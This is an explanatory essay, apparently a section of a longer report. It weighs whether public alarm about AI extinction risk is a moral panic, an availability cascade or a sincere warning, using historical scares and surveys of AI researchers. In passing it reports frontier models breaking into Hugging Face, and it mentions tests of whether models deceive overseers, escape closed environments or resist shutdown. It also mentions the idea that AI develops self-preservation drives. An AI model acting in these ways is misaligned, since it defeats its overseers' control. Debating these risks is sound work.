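A moral panic is a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, directed at a group or thing cast as dangerous. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the idea famous in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, in which "folk devils" are the people cast as villains. He had studied the reaction to scuffles between two groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside towns in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the damage, and politicians and magistrates treated the fights as a sign of national decline. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) quotes Cohen's account of how a panic usually unfolds. The public comes to see some group or condition as a threat to its values, the press stereotypes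 it, and respected people condemn it and offer remedies. The problem then fades or gets worse.

In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker used the term "moral entrepreneurs" for people who campaign for new rules or make a living enforcing them. He thought the campaigners were usually sincere. Enforcers have an incentive to show both that their work is succeeding and that the problem is still bad enough to need them. Critics see the same incentive in AI safety charities. But the term can apply even when the problem is real. It fits people who campaigned against slavery as well as people who campaigned against alcohol.

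### Whether AI alarm meets the five criteria

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for recognising a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Alarm about AI meets the first, since 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival.

There is hostility too, but its targets are unusual. Folk devils tend to be outsiders with little power, such as teenagers or drug users. Americans distrust Altman and Amodei, who are rich and influential and, unlike the Mods, issue many of the warnings themselves. A rogue machine could perhaps be the folk devil instead, but it would be an odd one because it doesn't exist yet.

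There is some consensus about AI among the public but little among politicians. Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, while President Trump sees a conspiracy against AI. Garland thinks a dispute in which both sides can make themselves heard looks less like a moral panic than a culture war, in which social groups fight over whose values should prevail.

Volatility means that alarm rises suddenly and may fade just as quickly. Attention to Coxon's resignation rose suddenly, but public opinion has been much steadier. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast hardly changed between February and September 2026.

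The remaining element is disproportion. The whole charge depends on it, because alarm in proportion to a danger is not a panic. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, argues that researchers can measure disproportion, and uses LSD in the 1960s as his example. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. The press reported that LSD damaged chromosomes, but paid much less attention when other scientists refuted this. Alcohol was causing hallucinations, reckless behaviour and harm to unborn children at the time, but there was no similar outcry about it.

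Goode also lists signs that alarm is out of proportion to the threat, including false horror stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words such as "plague" and "unprecedented". These signs work best for harms that people can count. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, complains that safety organisations described the break-in at Hugging Face too dramatically, and anyone can compare their descriptions with what happened. But human extinction has no past cases to count, and a person who correctly foresaw it would also use extreme language.

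Two people could agree about every headline and poll and still disagree about whether the alarm is out of proportion to the risk. Governments have done far too little if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and probably too much if the chance is one in a trillion. Calling the alarm a moral panic assumes that the risk is small, so the label can't be evidence that it is.

Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), concludes that nobody can judge scientifically whether a reaction is proportionate to a threat. This is too strong a claim for harms that can be counted, as the case of LSD shows, but it is nearly right for the risk of extinction.

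Garland's best example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern. He learned this by studying the material that people feared, and could not have learned it by analyzing the newspaper coverage.

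### Orben's cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben has a theory specifically about technology. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), she describes four stages that repeat with each new invention:

1. People come to see the technology as a powerful force that they can't control, and blame it for some problem in society.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists to find the answers.
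3. Scientists start almost from scratch, asking the same questions about addiction or violence that others asked about the previous technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and public worry moves on to something newer.

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham said comic books contributed to children's maladjustment, and Senator Estes Kefauver raised his own profile by investigating them. Similar alarm followed about television, video games and social media.

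Defenders of new technology like to cite this history. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American think tank, blames "generations of fear mongers" for alarms about everything from bicycles to email. But in Orben's account, a panic usually ends because people start worrying about something else, so its end doesn't prove the old technology was harmless. Orben now worries about missing real harms. In *Harmful effects of digital tech*, from St John's College, Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argue that research on technologies from social media to AI moves too slowly for society to hold companies to account.

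Her cycle fits some of the reaction to AI. Politicians have gained attention from the issue, and governments have asked scientists to study it. But most of her examples are about how media affect children, which has little to do with a machine escaping human control. The pattern by age is also different. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Yet young Americans, who use AI heavily, are the most pessimistic about its effect on society.

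The makers of the technology are behaving differently too. Radio manufacturers and comic book publishers did not warn that their products might kill everyone.

### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how an alarm can grow without anybody learning anything new. They start from the finding that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. The more often people repeat a claim, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems. In an availability cascade, this leads still more people to repeat the claim, whether or not it is true.

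Two kinds of social influence drive the process. People who know little about a danger reasonably rely on the judgment of others, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval, whatever they privately believe.

A simple model shows how an informational cascade can mislead sensible people. Suppose people say in turn whether a danger is real, and each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. If the first two people agree, the third should go along with them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their clues no longer affect the answers. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong 16% of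 the time (0.4 × 0.4). The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer in 16 of every 52 cases, or about 31%, whereas a thousand people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong.

Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic have read much of the same research and talk to each other, which is a reason not to count each endorsement of his warning as separate evidence. But Kuran and Sunstein note that people with good information of their own may resist a cascade, and Hubinger's job gives him more such information than almost anyone else has.

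Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and say their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. These entrepreneurs include companies that publicise huge court awards to win support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups that publicise disasters. Such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade.

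Lichtenberg applies the theory to Coxon's post and points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. Marc Andreessen, who has long dismissed fears of AI, similarly concedes in *Availability Cascades* that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is.

### The Luddites

Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, describes the alarm as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". "Eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world. The comparison to Luddism relies on a popular mistake about the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816.

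The Luddites of Nottinghamshire mostly attacked stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine that was already more than two hundred years old, so they could hardly have been frightened by its novelty. They objected to employers who cut pay, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship and used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. In Yorkshire, the croppers who finished woollen cloth by hand did face machines that could replace them, and within a few decades their trade had almost disappeared. Parliament responded to the attacks in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

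The Luddites fought over wages and control of their work, and the croppers among them were right about what the machines would do to them. Their modern equivalent is Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. Coxon's fear that AI will kill everyone has little in common with these worries about work and wages.

### The year 2000 bug, modified food and grey goo

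Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager warned of the consequences in an article called "Doomsday 2000". Some people later predicted power cuts, bank failures and food shortages. By common estimates, governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Critics then accused consultants of exaggerating the danger to win business. Many consultants had profited, and de Jager had given paid talks on the subject.

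Nobody knows how much damage the millennium bug would have done without the repairs, so it is hard to judge whether the alarm was exaggerated. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and also had few failures. But those countries relied less on computers, used some software that foreign firms had already repaired, and could fix small faults as they appeared. The warning that unrepaired software would fail was right. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a screening test for Down's syndrome. The predictions of social collapse remain untested. Smith's comparison with AI could as easily support spending heavily on safety.

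Genetically modified food is also a mixed case. Campaigners in the 1990s warned that "Frankenfoods" could cause allergies or poison people, that the crops could damage the environment, and that a few companies would control farming. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sound evidence that eating approved modified crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones. They also found that resistant weeds were a major problem and had spread where farmers relied too heavily on crops designed to survive weedkiller. Supporters accused environmental groups of frightening people to raise donations, and organic food companies of doing so to sell their products.

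"Grey goo" is the closest of the three to the fear of runaway AI. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. He was also the best-known promoter of the technology he was warning about. The chemist Richard Smalley, who thought such machines were impossible, accused him of scaring children rather than of making money. In 2004 Drexler argued that self-copying machines were unnecessary for manufacturing and that other dangers deserved more attention. His warning was premature, but it has not been shown to be false, because nobody has built such a machine.

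### Asbestos, lead, tobacco and CFCs

Other warnings were right, and industries resisted them for decades. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. The World Health Organization now estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff documented the danger in the 1960s, the industry attacked his credentials. Companies later accused the lawyers who sued them of profiteering, with some justification. In 2014 an American judge found that lawyers had withheld evidence to get more money from Garlock, a maker of asbestos gaskets, but their misconduct did not make the warnings about asbestos wrong.

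In 1925 public health scientists, including Alice Hamilton, warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Oil companies kept selling leaded petrol. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower scores on intelligence tests. Two psychologists who had served as experts for lead companies accused him of scientific misconduct, though not of seeking profit, and investigators cleared him. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

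Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and smoking still kills more than seven million people a year. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence, and a 1969 internal memo at one company described doubt as "our product". Defenders of smoking have also complained of an "anti-smoking industry" funded by public money.

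In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A trade magazine suggested that Rowland might be a Soviet agent. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs. Critics directed the charge of seeking profit mainly at DuPont, the largest producer, which came to support limits after years of opposition. They suspected that it wanted to sell its substitutes, but Molina and Rowland's warning was correct whatever DuPont's motive.

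In most of these cases, critics accused people of profiting from the warnings, and the accused sometimes did make money. But some of the warnings were right and others were exaggerated, so the charge was a poor guide to which warnings were right. The list is also a poor basis for judging how reliable AI's critics are about safety, because it includes only famous cases chosen for their outcomes.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

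The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report mostly about dangers that governments ignored for too long, contains a larger collection of cases. One chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), covers the opposite mistake, in which a government acts against a danger that turns out not to exist. The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works by critics of health scares and regulation. They then compared each claim with reviews by scientific bodies.

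| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

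Only four of the 88 met the definition of a false alarm. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, which began when a new strain infected twelve soldiers and killed one. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the vaccine killed or sickened some of them. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew.

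The count of four false alarms understates how often warnings are false, because a case qualified only if governments had acted on it and scientists had at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. This excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which large studies have contradicted, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Some of the other verdicts are debatable. The flavouring monosodium glutamate, for example, is among the 28 real risks, though food regulators generally consider it safe at ordinary levels.

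Experts also disagree about famous cases. Kuran and Sunstein treat the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, as a costly mistake, while Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk. Kuran and Sunstein also treat the alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, as a costly mistake, but Hansen and Tickner class that case as a trade-off between risks.

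The choice of cases matters even more. All 88 are warnings that critics had called false, not a random sample of warnings, so they can't support the chapter's conclusion that false alarms are rare in general. They are a better test of the critics, who by Hansen and Tickner's count were wrong about nearly a third of the dangers they dismissed and too hasty about another third.

### How much a record of false alarms can show

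Every prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. This limits what a list of failed predictions like Mueller's can show about the risk of extinction. Lesser disasters don't have this problem, and the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence that Morgenthau was too gloomy, though it may also owe something to luck or to leaders who took the warnings seriously.

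Even a perfect record of false alarms leaves more risk than critics might expect. According to a rule worked out by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has failed to occur in *n* similar trials has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of occurring in the next one. After 20 false alarms in a row, the chance that the next alarm is true would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. It would take 98 false alarms to bring the chance down to 1%, and nearly 10 million to reach the standard Price borrows from aviation. This crude rule assumes that the alarms are alike and that people begin with no idea how often alarms are true. Someone with good reasons for doubt could start much lower, but those reasons would have to come from knowledge of AI rather than from the list of past alarms.

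The record of the people now giving the warnings is more relevant than the history of radio or comic books. Sharp uses that record against Amodei, citing OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 and Amodei's warning in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He thinks people should treat AI leaders as activists who are "sometimes right but often wrong". It is fair to judge forecasters by their record, but a proper assessment would count all their forecasts, including successful ones such as the central claim about Mythos's hacking skills. Some forecasts also can't be judged until their deadlines pass, and Amodei gave his jobs forecast up to five years.

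Asbestos and tobacco companies resisted warnings that proved right, but these cases give AI safety advocates little support. Industries have also resisted plenty of mistaken warnings, so resistance is no sign that a warning is right. Doctors could also examine workers and smokers who were already ill, whereas nobody has seen AI take control of the world. The warning about CFCs is a closer parallel, because Molina and Rowland gave it before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. But other chemists could still test the reactions in a laboratory and measure the gases in the atmosphere. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to test whether models deceive their overseers, escape from closed environments or resist being shut down.

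## The view that the warnings are sincere

In an October 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies, that experts with no company ties are worried too, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". David Krueger expressed a similar view to the Canadian Parliament.

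Alexander argues against the charge that the warnings are deliberately deceptive. Critics such as Michael Serazio and Richard Seymour say that a sincere warning can still help sell AI, so they could accept everything he says about motives.

### What company leaders said before they had companies

In October 2013, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This was two years before OpenAI was founded and more than seven years before Anthropic was. Alexander dates Amodei's concern about superintelligence destroying humanity to this meeting.

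In 2013 Amodei was much calmer about AI than he is now. Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) begins with another participant recalling that he had often talked with Amodei about MIRI's bad strategy. Amodei then said he doubted that an AI built with opaque statistical methods "would necessarily be dangerous", though he could see how it might be. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that tries to maximise the number of smiling faces and ends up filling the universe with them. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. He also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions.

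Alexander therefore goes too far when he says the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. But Amodei was spending hours on the subject when he had nothing to sell, so his interest can't have started as marketing for Anthropic.

By 2017 Amodei's views were closer to his present ones. He was then on a two-person safety team at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, describes a presentation in which Hedley suggested that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's 2026 essays propose something similar. The presentation is better evidence of sincerity than a public speech would be, because Hedley gave it to OpenAI's executives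 and not to customers or reporters. Hedley also recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator in February 2015 when he wrote a blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity. OpenAI launched ten months later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage in which he said a machine probably wouldn't care about people either way, but might wipe us out in pursuit of some other goal. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he said in public that AI would most likely end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He evidently feared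 AI before he had an AI company, though he already had commercial ambitions as well.

In 2014, after investing in DeepMind, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". He later called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

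These early statements show where the leaders' beliefs came from, but not what has sustained them since. Anyone who thought in 2015 that AI would become the most powerful technology in history had a reason to fear it and a reason to start a company. People who believed this went into the AI business, which now rewards them for the belief. Nobody can know whether Amodei would be as alarmed today if he had stayed in biophysics.

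Sincere people can also exaggerate. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and says he constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. This is good evidence that he meant it, but it doesn't show that he judged danger well, since the models of those years, including GPT-2, did little harm.

### What AI researchers believe

Many researchers outside the AI companies share the fear, so it is unlikely to be only a product of company interests. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which gives him an interest in reassuring people.

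Surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than statements by a few famous people. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run a series of surveys asking researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Her latest covers 1,580 people who presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey was taken in 2024 but published in 2026, so the answers don't reflect any reaction to Claude Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face.

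Of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 edition, 1,321 saw the question in the form above, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 result is around the top of that range or above it.

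Only 15% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 took part, so worried people might be overrepresented. In an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how Grace tried to prevent this. She wrote to every author she could reach from six leading conferences and journals, paid people to take part, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". The most convincing check is the median answer among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. It was also 5%, and these respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm.

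In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, considered how much response bias could skew the results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, and 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, the true share among all researchers would be about 18%. A result of 50% would fall to 25%. Even a strong bias would leave a large minority of researchers who take the danger seriously.

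Some researchers object to the question itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, said the question encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should ask. Her answer is reasonable for the dispute about sincerity, which is about what researchers believe rather than whether they can forecast.

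A different question gives a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Asked about AI overall, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. This survey could be skewed too, because the analysed answers came from only about 4% of the people invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

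The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. But O'Donovan and colleagues' result counts against Alexander's claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies. Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going very badly and has made the danger a main theme of his public life. The typical researcher gives a lower number and worries most about something else.

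Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others thought advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and worried much more about catastrophe.

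| Survey | What researchers considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace's 2024 survey (Alexander) | The same outcome | Over half gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
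| Field | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |

The last two results add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that the danger deserves researchers' concern and that people exaggerate it. Krueger takes roughly the same view of chief executives, whose fear he considers real even if they sometimes exaggerate it to promote a product.

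Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. There were only about 18 of them, so the difference could easily be chance, and few may have worked at frontier AI companies. Still, one would expect the opposite result if people in the industry were exaggerating the danger for profit.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In his survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried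 also have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave participants short passages to read, some of them about the dangers of AI, their opinions hardly changed. An AI safety fellowship programme funded the study, and its fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

Opinion among researchers may have shifted since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

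### Insiders who gave up money or posts

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, though Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI gave up its claim to departing employees' shares after the press reported on these agreements, so he kept his equity. But he couldn't have known that when he refused, and someone who only wanted to profit from his warnings would have found it easier to sign. He then started a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

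Hinton gave up less when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had worked there for ten years, and said that his age was one of his reasons. He also said Google had acted responsibly, so he wasn't exposing his employer. Leaving let him talk about the danger without considering the effect on Google. Alexander is wrong to say that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, though Hinton has had none for most of the time he has been warning the public. His estimates of the risk range from 10% to 50%. He has explained that his own view is at the higher end, and that he lowers it because other experts he respects are less worried.

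Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit that works on alignment. He later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. In September 2026 he warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Semafor reported. Jacob Coxon's resignation that month is a similar case.

Alexander says there are dozens of others, but the companies employ thousands of people, and someone who leaves without any fear of AI doesn't make the news. A list of worried former employees therefore can't show what a typical employee thinks. It also can't show whether the leaders who stayed are sincere. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is evidence of his own sincerity, but Amodei and Altman have kept their posts and grown far more powerful. The nearest link between the two groups is Coxon's statement, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that he hears executives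 express more fear in private than in the press.

### Whether a plot would make business sense

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the dangers of AI. If talk of extinction were good for business, they would be expected to join in. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* that the technology was no more mysterious than a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies buy, so he would gain more than almost anyone from hype about AI's power.

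This is good evidence that the industry as a whole had no such strategy, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Microsoft sells software to cautious corporations that already know its name. A start-up needs attention and has to persuade talented people to join it instead of Google, so it might benefit from a message that would only alarm Microsoft's customers.

The leaders also became more optimistic in public, which is hard to explain if fear was their best sales pitch. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI raised more money. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct and "I think it's going to be great". In an essay the following year, the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about the benefits of AI, partly to counter his reputation for gloom.

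A cynic can explain Altman's changes differently. He warned of extinction in 2015, when he wanted to recruit idealistic researchers, and was reassuring when he wanted to please investors and hold off regulators. In September 2026, when the public was angry with the industry, he endorsed a slowdown. The dates fit this account, but they also fit the view that he changed his mind each time. The case for Amodei's sincerity is stronger than the case for Altman's because Amodei has been more consistent since 2017, and there is evidence of what he did inside OpenAI as well as what he told the public.

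Alexander's point that a plot would be dumb is evidence against one but doesn't rule it out. The warnings have indeed brought Anthropic subpoenas, hostile politicians and nervous bankers. But companies sometimes follow foolish plans, and a plan that looks foolish in 2026 may have looked clever in 2023.

### Why people build what they fear

Many people find the warnings hard to believe because the people who give them keep building AI. The companies' main explanation is that somebody else would build it anyway. Altman made this argument as early as 2015, in his email about Google. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was signed by employees of the companies, also blames competition.

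A sincere person could start an AI company to reduce the risk from AI, but this only works if the company reduces the risk more than it adds to it. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if she stays out of the industry. Her company might reduce this by five percentage points by developing safety methods and setting a good example. But another well-funded competitor also makes everyone else hurry, and if that adds seven points, she has raised the risk to 22%. Nobody can measure either effect, so the founder has to guess, and the prospect of becoming very rich may lead her to guess in favour of building without any dishonesty.

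Critics can point to the companies' history, in which founders who worried about careless rivals each added another company to the race. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI to put safety first, and Musk started xAI after he also fell out with OpenAI.

Krueger disputes the idea that the race can't be stopped. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he describes the chief executives as "desperate", because they think they are a few years from building something that scares them and want someone to step in. He says they are wrong to think nobody can. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and if no company anywhere could get these, the race couldn't continue at anything like its present speed. He also mentions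 less flattering reasons for carrying on. Some people want to make "tons of money". Others regard AI as humanity's natural successor and would be glad to see it take over, so expecting it to replace humanity gives them no reason to stop building it.

Krueger's remedy needs governments to act, and the US government has so far given the same answer as the companies. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A worldwide limit on chips would bind China too, but someone would have to negotiate it and check that every country complied. Without such a limit, a company that stopped alone might do little except fall behind its competitors.

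But a company can do a lot short of stopping. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after its models broke into Hugging Face. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to slow down together voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Competition explains why a frightened executive might not close the company, but it is a much weaker excuse for making no effort to arrange a slowdown with the others.

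## What a speaker's interest shows about the truth of a warning

Even if every warning about AI made money for the person who gave it, AI could still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. The usual form in this dispute is the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic dismisses a claim because the person making it stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. The studies may be sound even though their findings suit the industrialists.

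People can make the same mistake in a speaker's favour. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would lose her election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right. Likewise, the equity Jacob Coxon gave up doesn't make him right.

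### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive is irrelevant to an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Amodei's reasoning that companies in a race will neglect safety would be just as good or bad if an anonymous blogger had written it. But when he says that AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors, most people can't check the claim, so it matters whether he has a reason to mislead them.

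In his 1748 essay on miracles, which LOUIS's *Biography of David Hume* reproduces, David Hume wrote that people should be suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who hesitate or protest too violently, or who "have an interest in what they affirm". Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, applies the same idea to ad hominem arguments. An unreliable person's statement may be true, but it is less likely to be true than a reliable person's. Cook treats this as a first guess, which people should revise when they get data.

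A bad motive can weaken the support for a claim without giving a reason to think it false. Klement points out that a reliable method, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, makes a belief probably true, but an unreliable method doesn't make a belief probably false, since a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is still right half the time. To argue from a belief's origin that it is probably false, a critic would have to show that it came from a method that is wrong more often than right.

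Klement also explains when a critic may fairly bring up motives. People often argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why anyone holds it. Bernie Sanders argues roughly this way when he cites the fears of people who build AI, assuming they wouldn't be afraid without good reason. A critic can reply that money or company culture explains the fear just as well. If so, Sanders's argument fails, but the critic still hasn't shown that AI is safe. The lawmakers who call the warnings a money grab therefore have a possible answer to Sanders, but that answer doesn't justify doing nothing.

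### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

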